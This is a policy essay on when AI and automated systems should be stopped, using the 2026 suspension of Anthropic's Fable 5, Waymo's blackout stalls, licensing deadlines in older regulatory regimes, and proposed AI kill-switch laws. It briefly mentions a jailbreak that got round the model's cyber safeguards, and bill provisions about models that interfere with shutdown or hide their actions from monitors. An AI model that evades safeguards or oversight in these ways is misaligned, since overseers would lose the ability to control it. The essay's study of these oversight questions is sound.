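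Lutnick created a new requirement that Anthropic couldn't meet that evening, and the default was to stop until it got a licence. The company hadn't failed an existing check. Lutnick relied on export-control law in a new way. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had told companies for years that remote access to software wasn't an export.

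Under the government's letter, Americans could still use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. An overseer who wants a restricted mode has to base it on something the company can check, such as the account, the function or the type of request.

In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes running a script that tried the model about once a minute. The model stopped working for him at 9:59 p.m., a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived. He then got an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, which stayed available along with the company's other models.

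### What users lost

One customer, Legion, sued. It is an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. Legion told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). That's hard to accept in full, because Fable had been on sale for three days, Legion had managed without it before, and rivals who used Fable lost it at the same moment. Legion also had a legal reason to call the harm irreparable, since American courts usually require irreparable harm before they block an order quickly.

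The loss to people defending computer networks may have been more serious. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that by late May, partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a program for finding flaws in important software, had used models of this class to identify more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in a month. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the new models stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world, but gives no figures. The Pentagon and other US agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models, according to officials and company executives cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

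Some of the harm will come later if foreign customers decide American AI is too easy to switch off. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) raises this worry, and some European lawmakers called for more independence from American models.

### Whether the danger justified the stop

Anthropic and the government disagreed from the start. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, Anthropic called the problem a narrow jailbreak, meaning a trick that gets around a model's safeguards for one kind of task. It argued that recalling a model for this would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials treated every company the same way.

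IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He also confirmed that other departments had not conducted a review, and said the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026).

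Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks and found that less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same attack demonstration. If that's right, the stop prevented very little harm from this particular jailbreak, because an attacker could use another model. H should therefore include only the harm that a system adds beyond what people can already do without it.

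But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Officials may also have feared that if there was one way around the safeguards, there were others that would expose abilities only this model had. The government hasn't published the evaluation Kessler mentioned, so outsiders can't check whether that fear was reasonable. This secrecy also adds to the worry that officials could use such orders to punish companies they dislike.

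Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick on June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether anyone had invited Anthropic to pause or fix the model first, how long it had been given, and what it would have to do to restore access. A company can't restore access quickly if it doesn't know the conditions for doing so.

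### How the models came back

On June 26, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5. He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day, about 19 days after the cut-off.

According to a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls. Anthropic separately promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release.

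Anthropic also trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic, it blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it wasn't immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

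Fable therefore returned in a kind of restricted mode, with Opus 4.8 handling the riskier work. A cruder version of this might have been possible on June 12 if the company and the government had agreed beforehand to send all security-related requests to an older model whenever a jailbreak was suspected. Most users could then have kept Fable while engineers built a more precise fix.

The June stop was about as easy as stopping a major model gets, because almost nobody had depended on Fable for more than three days and a good substitute was already running. Stopping a model that companies have built into their work for two years would be far more disruptive, and the Fable case gives little indication of how much more.

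### Waymo's cars at the dark traffic lights

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases the car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it's safe to go, then waits for an answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the worker gives advice but doesn't drive the car.

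This worked for several hours. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that some lights were out by noon but that its cars had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m. Requests then rose far above normal, and workers took longer to answer. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

A queue like this can grow quickly even when staff are only slightly too slow. In a hypothetical example, if staff can answer 10 requests a minute and 12 arrive, 60 cars are waiting after half an hour, and the next car to stop will wait six minutes. The waiting cars also hold up traffic, including other Waymos. Stanford CIS, a law school center, pointed out that workers may need to free some cars before others can move, which is difficult if the company treats each car as a separate case.

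Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was new, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). On the day of the power cut, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the company had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

During those 11 hours the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. Some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the other 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. At least three Waymos obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

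City staff called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor finally phoned the company's chief executive and asked him to get the cars off the road.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that these cars generally stop and ask for help when their software can't decide what to do. He saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the episode an "operational management failure".

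Engineers call the safe state for a self-driving car a *minimal risk condition*, meaning a stable, stopped condition that keeps the risk of a crash low when the car can't or shouldn't continue its trip. A car parked at the side of the road usually meets that description, but one waiting at a dark junction for somebody to answer may block an ambulance.

The confirmation rule was fail-closed, which was sensible for one car on an ordinary day. It went wrong because hundreds of cars had the same reason to stop at once and all relied on the same group of workers. An AI company that stops a whole fleet of agents when a software checker fails could have the same problem.

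Waymo now gets an automatic alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. It can also mark part of a city as blacked out, so its cars send fewer requests and cross junctions "more decisively". This moves Waymo's default towards fail-open for power cuts it knows about. That's probably an improvement, since its cars got past more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But Waymo hasn't reported how many of those crossings a worker had to approve, and with fewer checks, workers will catch fewer of the software's mistakes.

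### Making a stop cheaper

Fable's users could switch to an older model within minutes, but an ambulance crew stuck behind a stalled car had no substitute for the street. If a fallback model cuts the cost of stopping by four-fifths, C in the cost comparison falls from $0.5 million to $0.1 million a day, and stopping becomes the cheapest choice once p is above about 2.7%, instead of 13%. A regulator that wants to be able to stop systems over fairly weak evidence should therefore care a lot about whether they have fallbacks.

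The fallback must not have the same fault as the system it replaces. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could identify the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. If the government was right to worry about that ability, Anthropic was sending users to another model that had it. The fallback also needs enough computing power to serve all the redirected users at once, or they will end up in a queue like Waymo's.

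Advance notice helps when the date of a stop is predictable. An employer knows a year ahead when its hiring tool's audit will expire, so the vendor could send a warning a month before and again a week before. But notice is risky when the problem is a weakness that criminals could exploit, since they would learn how long they had left to use it. In that case it's better to warn hospitals and other critical users privately, or to restrict the dangerous function immediately and give notice only of the full shutdown.

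A company can also stop a system in stages. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. At first it let trips already under way continue so that riders would reach their destinations. An AI agent may need similar care. If it is halfway through moving a company's records from one database to another, stopping it instantly could leave both unusable, while stopping it after the current batch would do little damage. The company would turn away new work, let the agent reach a safe stopping point, and then switch it off. This needs a time limit, or an agent doing something dangerous could carry on for hours.

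A plan for stopping an AI system isn't reliable until somebody has tested it. Waymo had trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars, yet the city couldn't reach the company by phone when it needed to. A drill with one stalled car wouldn't have revealed the problem, because one call and one request would have been easy to answer. Companies need to test shutdowns at close to full scale, including the phone lines and the fallback.

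### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the letter to Lutnick, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill, which hasn't become law, would have the Department of Homeland Security write rules requiring large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. It would initially cover companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from models that each took more than $100 million of computing power to develop.

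*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a duty to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system. The bill itself is weaker on throttling. The Homeland Security Secretary only has to consider requiring graded measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but could then lawfully require only an off switch.

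The Secretary could order a company to use these powers only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. These include a model interfering with a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or behaving in an unintended way that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage. An overdue audit wouldn't count. The Fable jailbreak probably wouldn't have counted either, although Lieu's office presents it as one of the problems the bill would address. The ability to suspend a pattern of use might still have helped in June, when the government was concerned about a particular way of prompting the model.

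Once the Secretary has issued an order, the company must obey it, even while seeking reconsideration. It has 48 hours to ask, and the request fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. This strict default is reasonable after a disaster, and the timetable is clearer than anything in Lutnick's letter.

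The bill requires companies to tell users about an order as far as practicable, but only after the order arrives. Homeland Security must also check that a company has carried out an order, but the bill doesn't expressly require a drill beforehand. Congress could require a partial shutdown test once a year, much as railway crews test a train's brakes before it leaves.

### The missing figures

Overseers need real data to compare the harms, and companies hold most of it. Anthropic could use its records to count how many Fable users moved to Opus 4.8, how many left and how many automated tasks failed in the first hour, day and week. Those figures would show how the harm from a stop changes over time. They would be more useful if hospitals and network defenders also reported what they had been unable to do.

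Waymo has been slow to share data on its stalled cars. In January, when Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported on a hearing before the state regulator, the company asserted that the data was confidential. It disclosed the number of stops three weeks later. In March it still declined to tell city officials how long the cars had blocked traffic or how many cars there were for each remote worker. Without those two figures, nobody can work out how much harm the stops did or how large an emergency the company could handle.

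The value of p is the hardest to find. An overseer would have to record every failed or missed check, have someone test the system afterwards, and count how often the system was dangerous. The nuclear industry did something like this when it searched its incident reports for missed tests. To find r, testers could attack the same system in its normal and restricted modes and compare how often they succeeded.

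Ordinary outages could supply some of the missing evidence about C. AI services sometimes go down for an hour or two, and a hospital could record each time which tasks stopped, what staff used instead and whether any patient came to harm. Testing longer stops would require planned drills. If most patients' care continued safely through a full day without the model, a fail-closed default would be much easier to defend there. The drill should include other hospitals that rely on the same fallback, because a test at one hospital wouldn't show whether the fallback could serve them all at once.

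## What happens when a licence expires or the regulator does not answer

A company can do everything the law asks and still have no licence because an official hasn't decided yet. The default then determines who bears the consequences of the delay. The public bears the risk that the system is dangerous if it runs in the meantime, while the developer loses revenue and users lose the service if it stays off.

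No AI licensing scheme has run long enough to show how officials and companies behave under either rule, so the evidence has to come from older regimes for chemicals, guns, drugs and medical devices, where authorities have been missing deadlines for years. Those products change more slowly than AI models, so the lengths of their deadlines are a poor guide to how long deadlines for AI should be. The ways applicants and reviewers respond to a deadline are more likely to apply to AI.

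### Licences that outlive their expiry date

In the United States, under 5 U.S.C. 558(c), a federal licence for a continuing activity stays valid past its expiry date until the agency makes a final decision on renewal, provided the holder made a "timely and sufficient application". The Maine Legislature's *§10002. Expiration* has a nearly identical rule for state licences. Without such a rule, an agency could close a business by not answering its renewal application.

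The rule gives the holder a strong reason to file a complete application on time, because otherwise it loses the protection. After filing, the holder has little reason to want a quick decision, since the old licence continues on the old terms and the new one might be stricter. The agency is under less pressure too, because the company that would normally complain about a delay is content with it.

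A reactor at the Indian Point nuclear plant, north of New York City, ran for almost five years past the expiry date on its licence while the NRC reviewed its renewal. The plant's owner, Entergy, applied in 2007 to renew the licences of two reactors. The first licence was due to expire in September 2013, but objections from New York State and environmental groups prolonged the review, and the NRC didn't renew it until September 2018. During the extra years, the plant's operating rules stayed in force and NRC inspectors stayed on site.

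An agency can still stop a dangerous activity while a licence renewal is pending. Under the same section, an agency that wants to withdraw a licence must normally give the holder written notice and a chance to comply first. It can skip both steps if the holder broke the rules willfully or if public health, interest or safety requires faster action.

For the New York hiring tool, a similar rule would protect an employer that booked its new audit two months before the old one expired and was still waiting for the auditor, but not one that forgot to book. That seems fairer than the current law, under which both are in breach on the same day, and it would give employers a reason to book early. The rule would work less well for a frontier model that has gained new tools and abilities since its last approval, because the old licence would in effect cover a different system. Legislators could end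 the protection whenever the system changes significantly.

### New chemicals before and after 2016

US chemicals law offers the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two defaults, because Congress replaced one with the other. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. The EPA could extend this period, but if it had not responded by the end, the company could start production.

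The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that companies had submitted about 32,000 new chemicals since 1979 and that the EPA had acted to reduce the risks of some 3,500 of them, or 11%. The EPA estimated that only about 15% of the companies' notices included any health or safety test data.

The law didn't require companies to test a chemical before notifying the EPA, and the EPA needed some evidence of risk or heavy exposure before it could demand tests. So a company that tested voluntarily spent money on data that might give the agency a reason to object. This is the opposite of a penalty default, because the company did best by not producing the information.

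EPA scientists screened new chemicals by comparing them with similar known ones. They dropped many cases because they saw little to worry about, so the agency's silence didn't always mean neglect. But outsiders couldn't easily tell a chemical that staff had examined and cleared from one they hadn't had time to examine properly.

Since June 2016, the EPA has had to make a finding on every new chemical before a company can start producing it. If the agency misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee and still finish the review.

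| | Before June 2016 | Since June 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| If the EPA is silent after 90 days | Company may start production | Company must wait, and the EPA refunds its fee |
| Share of notices with a formal finding, according to the EPA | About 20% | All that complete the review |
| Who bears the cost of delay | Workers and the public | The company and its customers |

Reviews became much slower. By early 2017, about 600 cases were waiting, roughly twice the usual number. In *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), the GAO reported that the EPA typically finished fewer than one in ten reviews within 90 days from 2017 to 2022, and attributed this partly to poor workforce planning. The refund evidently put little pressure on the agency to finish on time, and it was worth little to a company waiting to sell a product.

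The stricter default didn't remove the pressure to approve chemicals either. In 2021, EPA scientists alleged that managers had pushed them to play down the risks of new chemicals, and the agency's inspector general later found that managers had retaliated against some of them. A manager who wanted a chemical on the market could let the review period expire under the old law, but now needs a scientist to sign a favorable finding, which at least creates a record and gives the scientist a chance to object.

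These figures show that requiring an answer produces more findings and longer waits. They don't show how much harm the findings prevented, because nobody has compared the health effects of chemicals that entered the market under the two rules. Congress also changed the safety standard in 2016, so the default isn't the only reason for the slower reviews.

### Gun sales after three business days

A licensed gun dealer requests a background check on a buyer from the FBI or, in some states, a state agency, and usually gets an answer within minutes. If the check is still open after three business days, federal law lets the dealer complete the sale.

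The FBI keeps checking and sometimes discovers that the buyer wasn't allowed to have a gun. Its figures show about 4,200 such cases in 2016, nearly 3,000 in 2019 and about 5,800 in 2020, when gun sales surged during the pandemic. In each case the FBI asked the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives to get the gun back.

In April 2015, Dylann Roof bought a pistol after three business days had passed without an answer from the FBI on his background check. The examiner had failed to find a police report of his drug possession, which would have blocked the sale. Two months later, Roof killed nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina.

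The yearly figures are probably too low, because the FBI deletes checks that are still unfinished after about 88 days. Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, reported in 2019 that the bureau had left at least 1.1 million checks unfinished since 2014. Many of those buyers may never have collected a gun, and most were probably entitled to one. But when a check is never finished, nobody learns whether the sale was a mistake. An AI regulator that closed its file once a deadline passed would also not learn whether the system should have been allowed.

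Defenders of the deadline point out that without it, officials could deny people a constitutional right by being slow. AI developers have a weaker claim to such a deadline, although a delay can still cost them a lot of money.

Gun dealers can still refuse a sale when the FBI hasn't answered by the deadline. Walmart has required a positive answer since 2002. Cloud companies and large customers could likewise refuse a model that reached the market only because a regulator was late. In 2022, Congress also gave the FBI up to ten business days to check a buyer under 21 whose juvenile record may disqualify them. Because the extra time depends on a specific warning sign, most other buyers don't wait any longer.

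### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Deadlines can affect a regulator's decisions even when silence never counts as approval. A 1992 law that had drug companies pay for faster reviews came with targets for how quickly the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide on most applications, later 10 months for an ordinary drug and 6 months for a priority one. If the FDA missed a target, the drug stayed off the market, but the agency had to explain the delay to Congress and to the companies paying the fees.

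Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested for unintended effects of this pressure in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), published in the New England Journal of Medicine. They found that approvals bunched in the last two months before the deadline. They then compared how drugs approved in those two months and drugs approved at other times fared after going on sale.

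| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before the deadline, relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker stops selling one or more forms of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are very wide because few drugs have such problems. The first result is compatible with anything from a small difference to an extremely large one, and reclassifying a handful of drugs could change it a lot.

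The dispute was about reclassification. Clark Nardinelli and two colleagues at the FDA wrote to the journal, saying that the study's data contained errors and contesting its conclusion. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected the data and published revised estimates, but maintained that the basic pattern held. The table gives the original odds, which shouldn't be used to measure how dangerous deadlines are.

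*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and other colleagues, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees also suggested that deadlines cut into discussion late in the review. This makes the link more believable, though Carpenter led both studies. Part of the link could also arise because reviewers approve easy drugs early and take until the last weeks over difficult ones, which would have more problems under any timetable.

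The FDA's deadline was mild, which is worrying for AI. Reviewers who hurry to avoid explaining a missed deadline to Congress would presumably hurry more if missing it automatically released the product.

### Medical-device certificates

The EU adopted a stricter medical device law in 2017, after scandals that included breast implants filled with industrial silicone. Problems arose with devices that doctors were already using. Their makers needed new certificates from notified bodies, the outside testing organisations that also assess some AI systems. The old certificates would expire by May 26, 2024 at the latest.

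By October 2022, makers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission's January 2023 proposal to change the law. About 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. The notified bodies estimated that, at their current pace, they would issue around 7,000 new ones by then.

A strict default would therefore have removed thousands of devices from hospitals, mostly because of a backlog. The Commission warned of shortages, and EU legislators changed the law in March 2023 to give high-risk devices, such as most implants, until the end of 2027 and lower-risk ones until the end of 2028.

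To qualify for the extension, a maker had to apply for its new certificate by May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by that September. The device had to keep meeting the old rules, undergo no significant design changes, and pose no unacceptable risk. The extension resembles the American rule on pending renewals, but EU legislators adopted it only a year before the final date. If they had included it in 2017, makers would have known that they would be protected only if they applied on time.

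Makers were partly to blame, since EU device regulators had publicly urged them in 2022 not to leave their applications until the end. Some may have guessed, correctly, that no government would let hospitals run out of equipment. Makers that had paid for an early certificate then had to compete with others that were given several more years to get one.

This is an uncomfortable precedent for AI because the more hospitals depend on a model, the less believable it is that its licence will be allowed to lapse. A threat to stop the model therefore works best before hospitals depend on it. There must also be enough reviewers for the certificates due to expire. Governments can foresee a shortage years ahead and can reduce it by staggering expiry dates.

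### What applicants and officials learn to do

*Deemed approval* is permission that takes effect automatically when the regulator misses its deadline to decide. It rewards applicants for making their files slow to review. A developer could leave out awkward test results, answer questions on the last permitted day, or bury the important pages among thousands of others.

Suppose a regulator receives 100 applications a month and has the staff to review 80, so the other 20 systems are approved by default when it does not answer. If 10 of the 100 systems are dangerous and the unread applications are a random selection, about 2 dangerous systems are approved without review each month. If the owners of dangerous systems make their applications so hard to read that half of them go unread, that number rises to 5, which is a quarter of the systems approved without review.

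Officials facing a deadline can refuse to accept a file as complete, so that the clock never starts. They can also reject an application they would have approved with another month, or ask the applicant to withdraw and start again. Under the US Clean Water Act, a state that doesn't act on a request for certification within a year loses its say over the project. California and Oregon agreed with the owner of a group of dams on the Klamath River that it would withdraw and resubmit the same request every year, and they kept this up for more than a decade. In 2019, a federal appeals court ruled that the states had given up their power by doing so.

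*Deemed refusal* has the opposite effect. An official who approves a harmful system may face a public inquiry, whereas one who never answers has refused it without giving a reason. With the same invented figures but no approval by silence, the queue grows by 20 applications a month. After a year it holds 240, which is three months' work. A developer whose system would earn $10 million a month then loses $30 million while waiting, however safe the system is. A small company may be less able to survive that loss than a large one.

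Deemed refusal, where the law treats a regulator's silence as a refusal, is better for an applicant than silence with no legal effect, because the applicant can appeal a refusal. French law treated an authority's silence as a refusal for more than a century, partly so that people could go to court. In 2013, France changed the rule so that two months of silence generally counts as approval, but with many exceptions. If an AI law had no rule for silence, a developer waiting for an answer could not sell its model and would have no decision to challenge, though an American court can sometimes order a slow agency to decide.

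When a regulator misses a deadline, the law could provide for something between full approval and full refusal. It could send the file to a more senior official, who would have to give written reasons for any further delay. Or it could allow a limited release, perhaps to a few thousand users and with the riskiest functions switched off. The developer would gain something from a limited release but would still want a full decision, and the official's delay wouldn't expose everyone to the system. Limited release doesn't work if the developer wants to publish the model's weights, because nobody can limit the copies.

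### What AI bills provide if the reviewer is late

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators introduced that December, would have given a regulator a deadline for reviewing AI models but set no consequence for missing it. The bill, which lapsed without passing, would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models that might help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. In AGORA's copy of the bill, a developer must test its model, notify the office and submit the results. The office may then start a review, which it must finish within 90 days of accepting the notice.

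Under the bill, a developer could be banned from releasing a model only after a review, and developers that weren't banned would not have needed approval. A developer that got no answer would therefore have been free to release its model. The bill didn't expressly require developers to wait for the 90 days to pass, so, read literally, it would have allowed a developer to send its notice and release the model on the same day. The Commerce Secretary could have closed this gap with regulations on timing.

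The office might still have been able to ban a model after the deadline, because American courts usually let an agency act late unless the law sets a consequence for missing the deadline. But a ban on day 100 would achieve little if the developer had published the weights on day 91.

Once the office had banned a model, the default would have reversed. The developer could ask for a second review, which the office had to carry out within another 90 days, but the ban stayed in place if the office missed that deadline. This reversal is sensible, since by then an official had found a real risk. The weakness is that the 90 days began only when the office accepted the notice, and the bill set no deadline for accepting it.

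Under the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, the government's restrictions expire instead. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew a final order only with a new finding. If the Secretary does nothing, the developer can use the model again.

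An end date would prevent a repeat of the letter Anthropic received in June, which had none. But a model could then return to use because an official missed the renewal deadline, even if the danger hadn't changed. No other agency could step in on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, because the same section would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. A short automatic extension while the Secretary considers a renewal would make an accidental lapse less likely, provided the Secretary could use it only once.

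Outside assessors could cause a second delay. The largest developers would have to hire an *independent verification organisation*, a private assessor with a government licence. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write rules on licensing these assessors, but the rulemaking section sets no deadline for deciding on their applications. If the department licensed only one or two, developers could face the same shortage as Europe's device makers. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The summary includes no time limit for the Secretary's decision, and the referral doesn't itself stop the model.

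Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three main bills before Congress, with no binding federal safety standards. The table uses the July version.

| Proposal or policy | If the official does nothing |
|---|---|
| 2024 Act, first review | Developer may release the model |
| 2024 Act, second review after a ban | Ban stays |
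| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | Restriction ends after 45 or 90 days |
| MONITOR Act, approval before release | Model stays unreleased, unless the law adds a deadline |
| SAFE AI Act, power to block a release | Release presumably goes ahead |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developer may legally release the model |

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a late report from the Energy Department probably wouldn't delay a developer that had cooperated. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill treats open-source release the same way, so even an irreversible release could go ahead before the report arrived.

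The executive order shows that the legal default may differ from what happens in practice. According to Mondaq, a legal commentary site, officials cut the order's voluntary early-access period from a planned 90 days to at most 30. Nothing in the order requires a developer to wait for an answer. Yet according to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 but waited for the administration's reported approval. If the administration had not answered, its silence would probably have worked as a refusal, at least for a while, and OpenAI would have had no published deadline to point to.

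### Testing the rules on AI

Evidence is lacking on how often a late review would have found something serious. A licensing office could collect it by finishing every review, even after a system has gone on the market because the office did not answer in time, and publishing what it found. The gun figures exist only because the FBI continues its checks after the three days are up. The office should also record when each application arrived, when it accepted the file, how long it waited for the developer's answers and when it decided. The 2024 bill would have required yearly statistics on the number and outcomes of reviews, but not on how late they were.

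Those records would show whether systems approved because the office missed its deadline are more dangerous than systems it reviewed on time. For common products such as hiring tools, the office could also set deadlines at random, giving some applications 60 days and others 120. Independent testers could examine the systems a year later without knowing which deadline had applied. That would separate the effect of a rushed review from the effect of a difficult case, which the drug studies couldn't fully do.

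If 10% of the systems with short deadlines and 5% of the others were dangerous, the office would need about 430 systems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. New York City alone might have enough hiring tools for this comparison, but the few frontier labs won't release that many models in a decade.

For frontier models, officials will have to learn from individual cases. Three months after missing a deadline, an office could publish what its finished review found and whether it would have blocked or restricted the release. The case for making developers wait would be much stronger if several late reviews found serious dangers that the developers had missed. If the reviews kept finding nothing new, it would be harder to justify keeping a model from its users until its review was finished.

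## Whether stop rules are carried out when a deadline is missed

In 2024, the White House ordered federal agencies to switch off any AI systems that lacked basic safeguards by a fixed date. Frontier developers had been promising since 2023 to hold back models they couldn't make safe. These should be favorable cases for a fail-closed default, because the organisations bound by the rules could stop the systems themselves, although they could also grant exceptions or rewrite the rules.

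### The order to federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, gave the order in March 2024 in a memorandum on how agencies use AI, known as M-24-10. The memo set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Agencies had to assess each system's purpose, risks and data quality, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. They also had to test the system in realistic conditions and have the results independently assessed, according to HIMSS (2024), a health-technology association.

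An agency that hadn't done this by December 1, 2024 had to stop using the system or get a one-year extension from OMB, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). It had to request the extension by October 15, nearly seven weeks before the deadline, with a justification and a plan for limiting the risk. Agency leaders could also keep a system running if they could explain why stopping it would endanger safety or rights, or impede the agency's work, according to IAPP. One commenter doubted that OMB had the legal power to make agencies stop, but OMB kept the requirement, according to its response to public comments (OMB, 2024).

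*Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, the government's page for its 2024 list of AI systems, repeats the stop rule and links to the list. The list shows where agencies were still working on safeguards. Nobody appears to have published how many systems agencies switched off because of the deadline.

On April 3, 2025, the Trump administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which gave agencies another 365 days to comply. The new stop date was 16 months after the first, so even an agency with a one-year extension got four more months without asking.

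M-25-21 covers *high-impact* AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. It requires seven minimum practices:

- testing before use
- an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review
- monitoring for harmful effects
- training for the system's operators
- human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
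- human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- a way for users and the public to give feedback

If a high-impact system doesn't meet the requirements, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. Small pilot projects, national security systems and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

The section on high-impact AI allows waivers but not extensions. Each agency's Chief AI Officer can waive a practice after concluding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must certify each year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must publish a summary of its waivers and the reasons for them, or announce that it has none. These are good conditions, but M-25-21 also makes the officer who grants the waivers responsible for promoting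 the agency's use of AI.

### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that some agencies stopped using AI systems, some reclassified them, and some did not answer.

| Agency | What it did, according to its statements and inventory |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Retired four high-impact systems or moved them back to development; reported on the practices for 90 others |
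| Labor | Paused or discontinued any system that fell short, but gave no number |
| NASA | Removed systems that fell short; hadn't finished the independent review of its one high-impact system |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; listed no appeal process for two other systems |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one system as not high-impact; hadn't finished the practices for another already in use |
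| Energy | Reclassified two systems as not high-impact; waived an independent review for a third |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services | Posted no updated inventory and didn't reply |

The rule did make some agencies act. Veterans Affairs pulled back about 4% of its deployed high-impact systems, which it might have left running if there had been no deadline. But there is no government-wide count of the systems stopped, and no government-wide audit of the deadline appears to exist. FedScoop's survey relies mostly on agencies' own reports.

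Those reports don't always show compliance. NASA told FedScoop that its high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. The Environmental Protection Agency was still using a system that hadn't met every requirement. Read literally, M-25-21 required both agencies to stop using those systems or waive the missing practices. FedScoop doesn't report that either agency did so.

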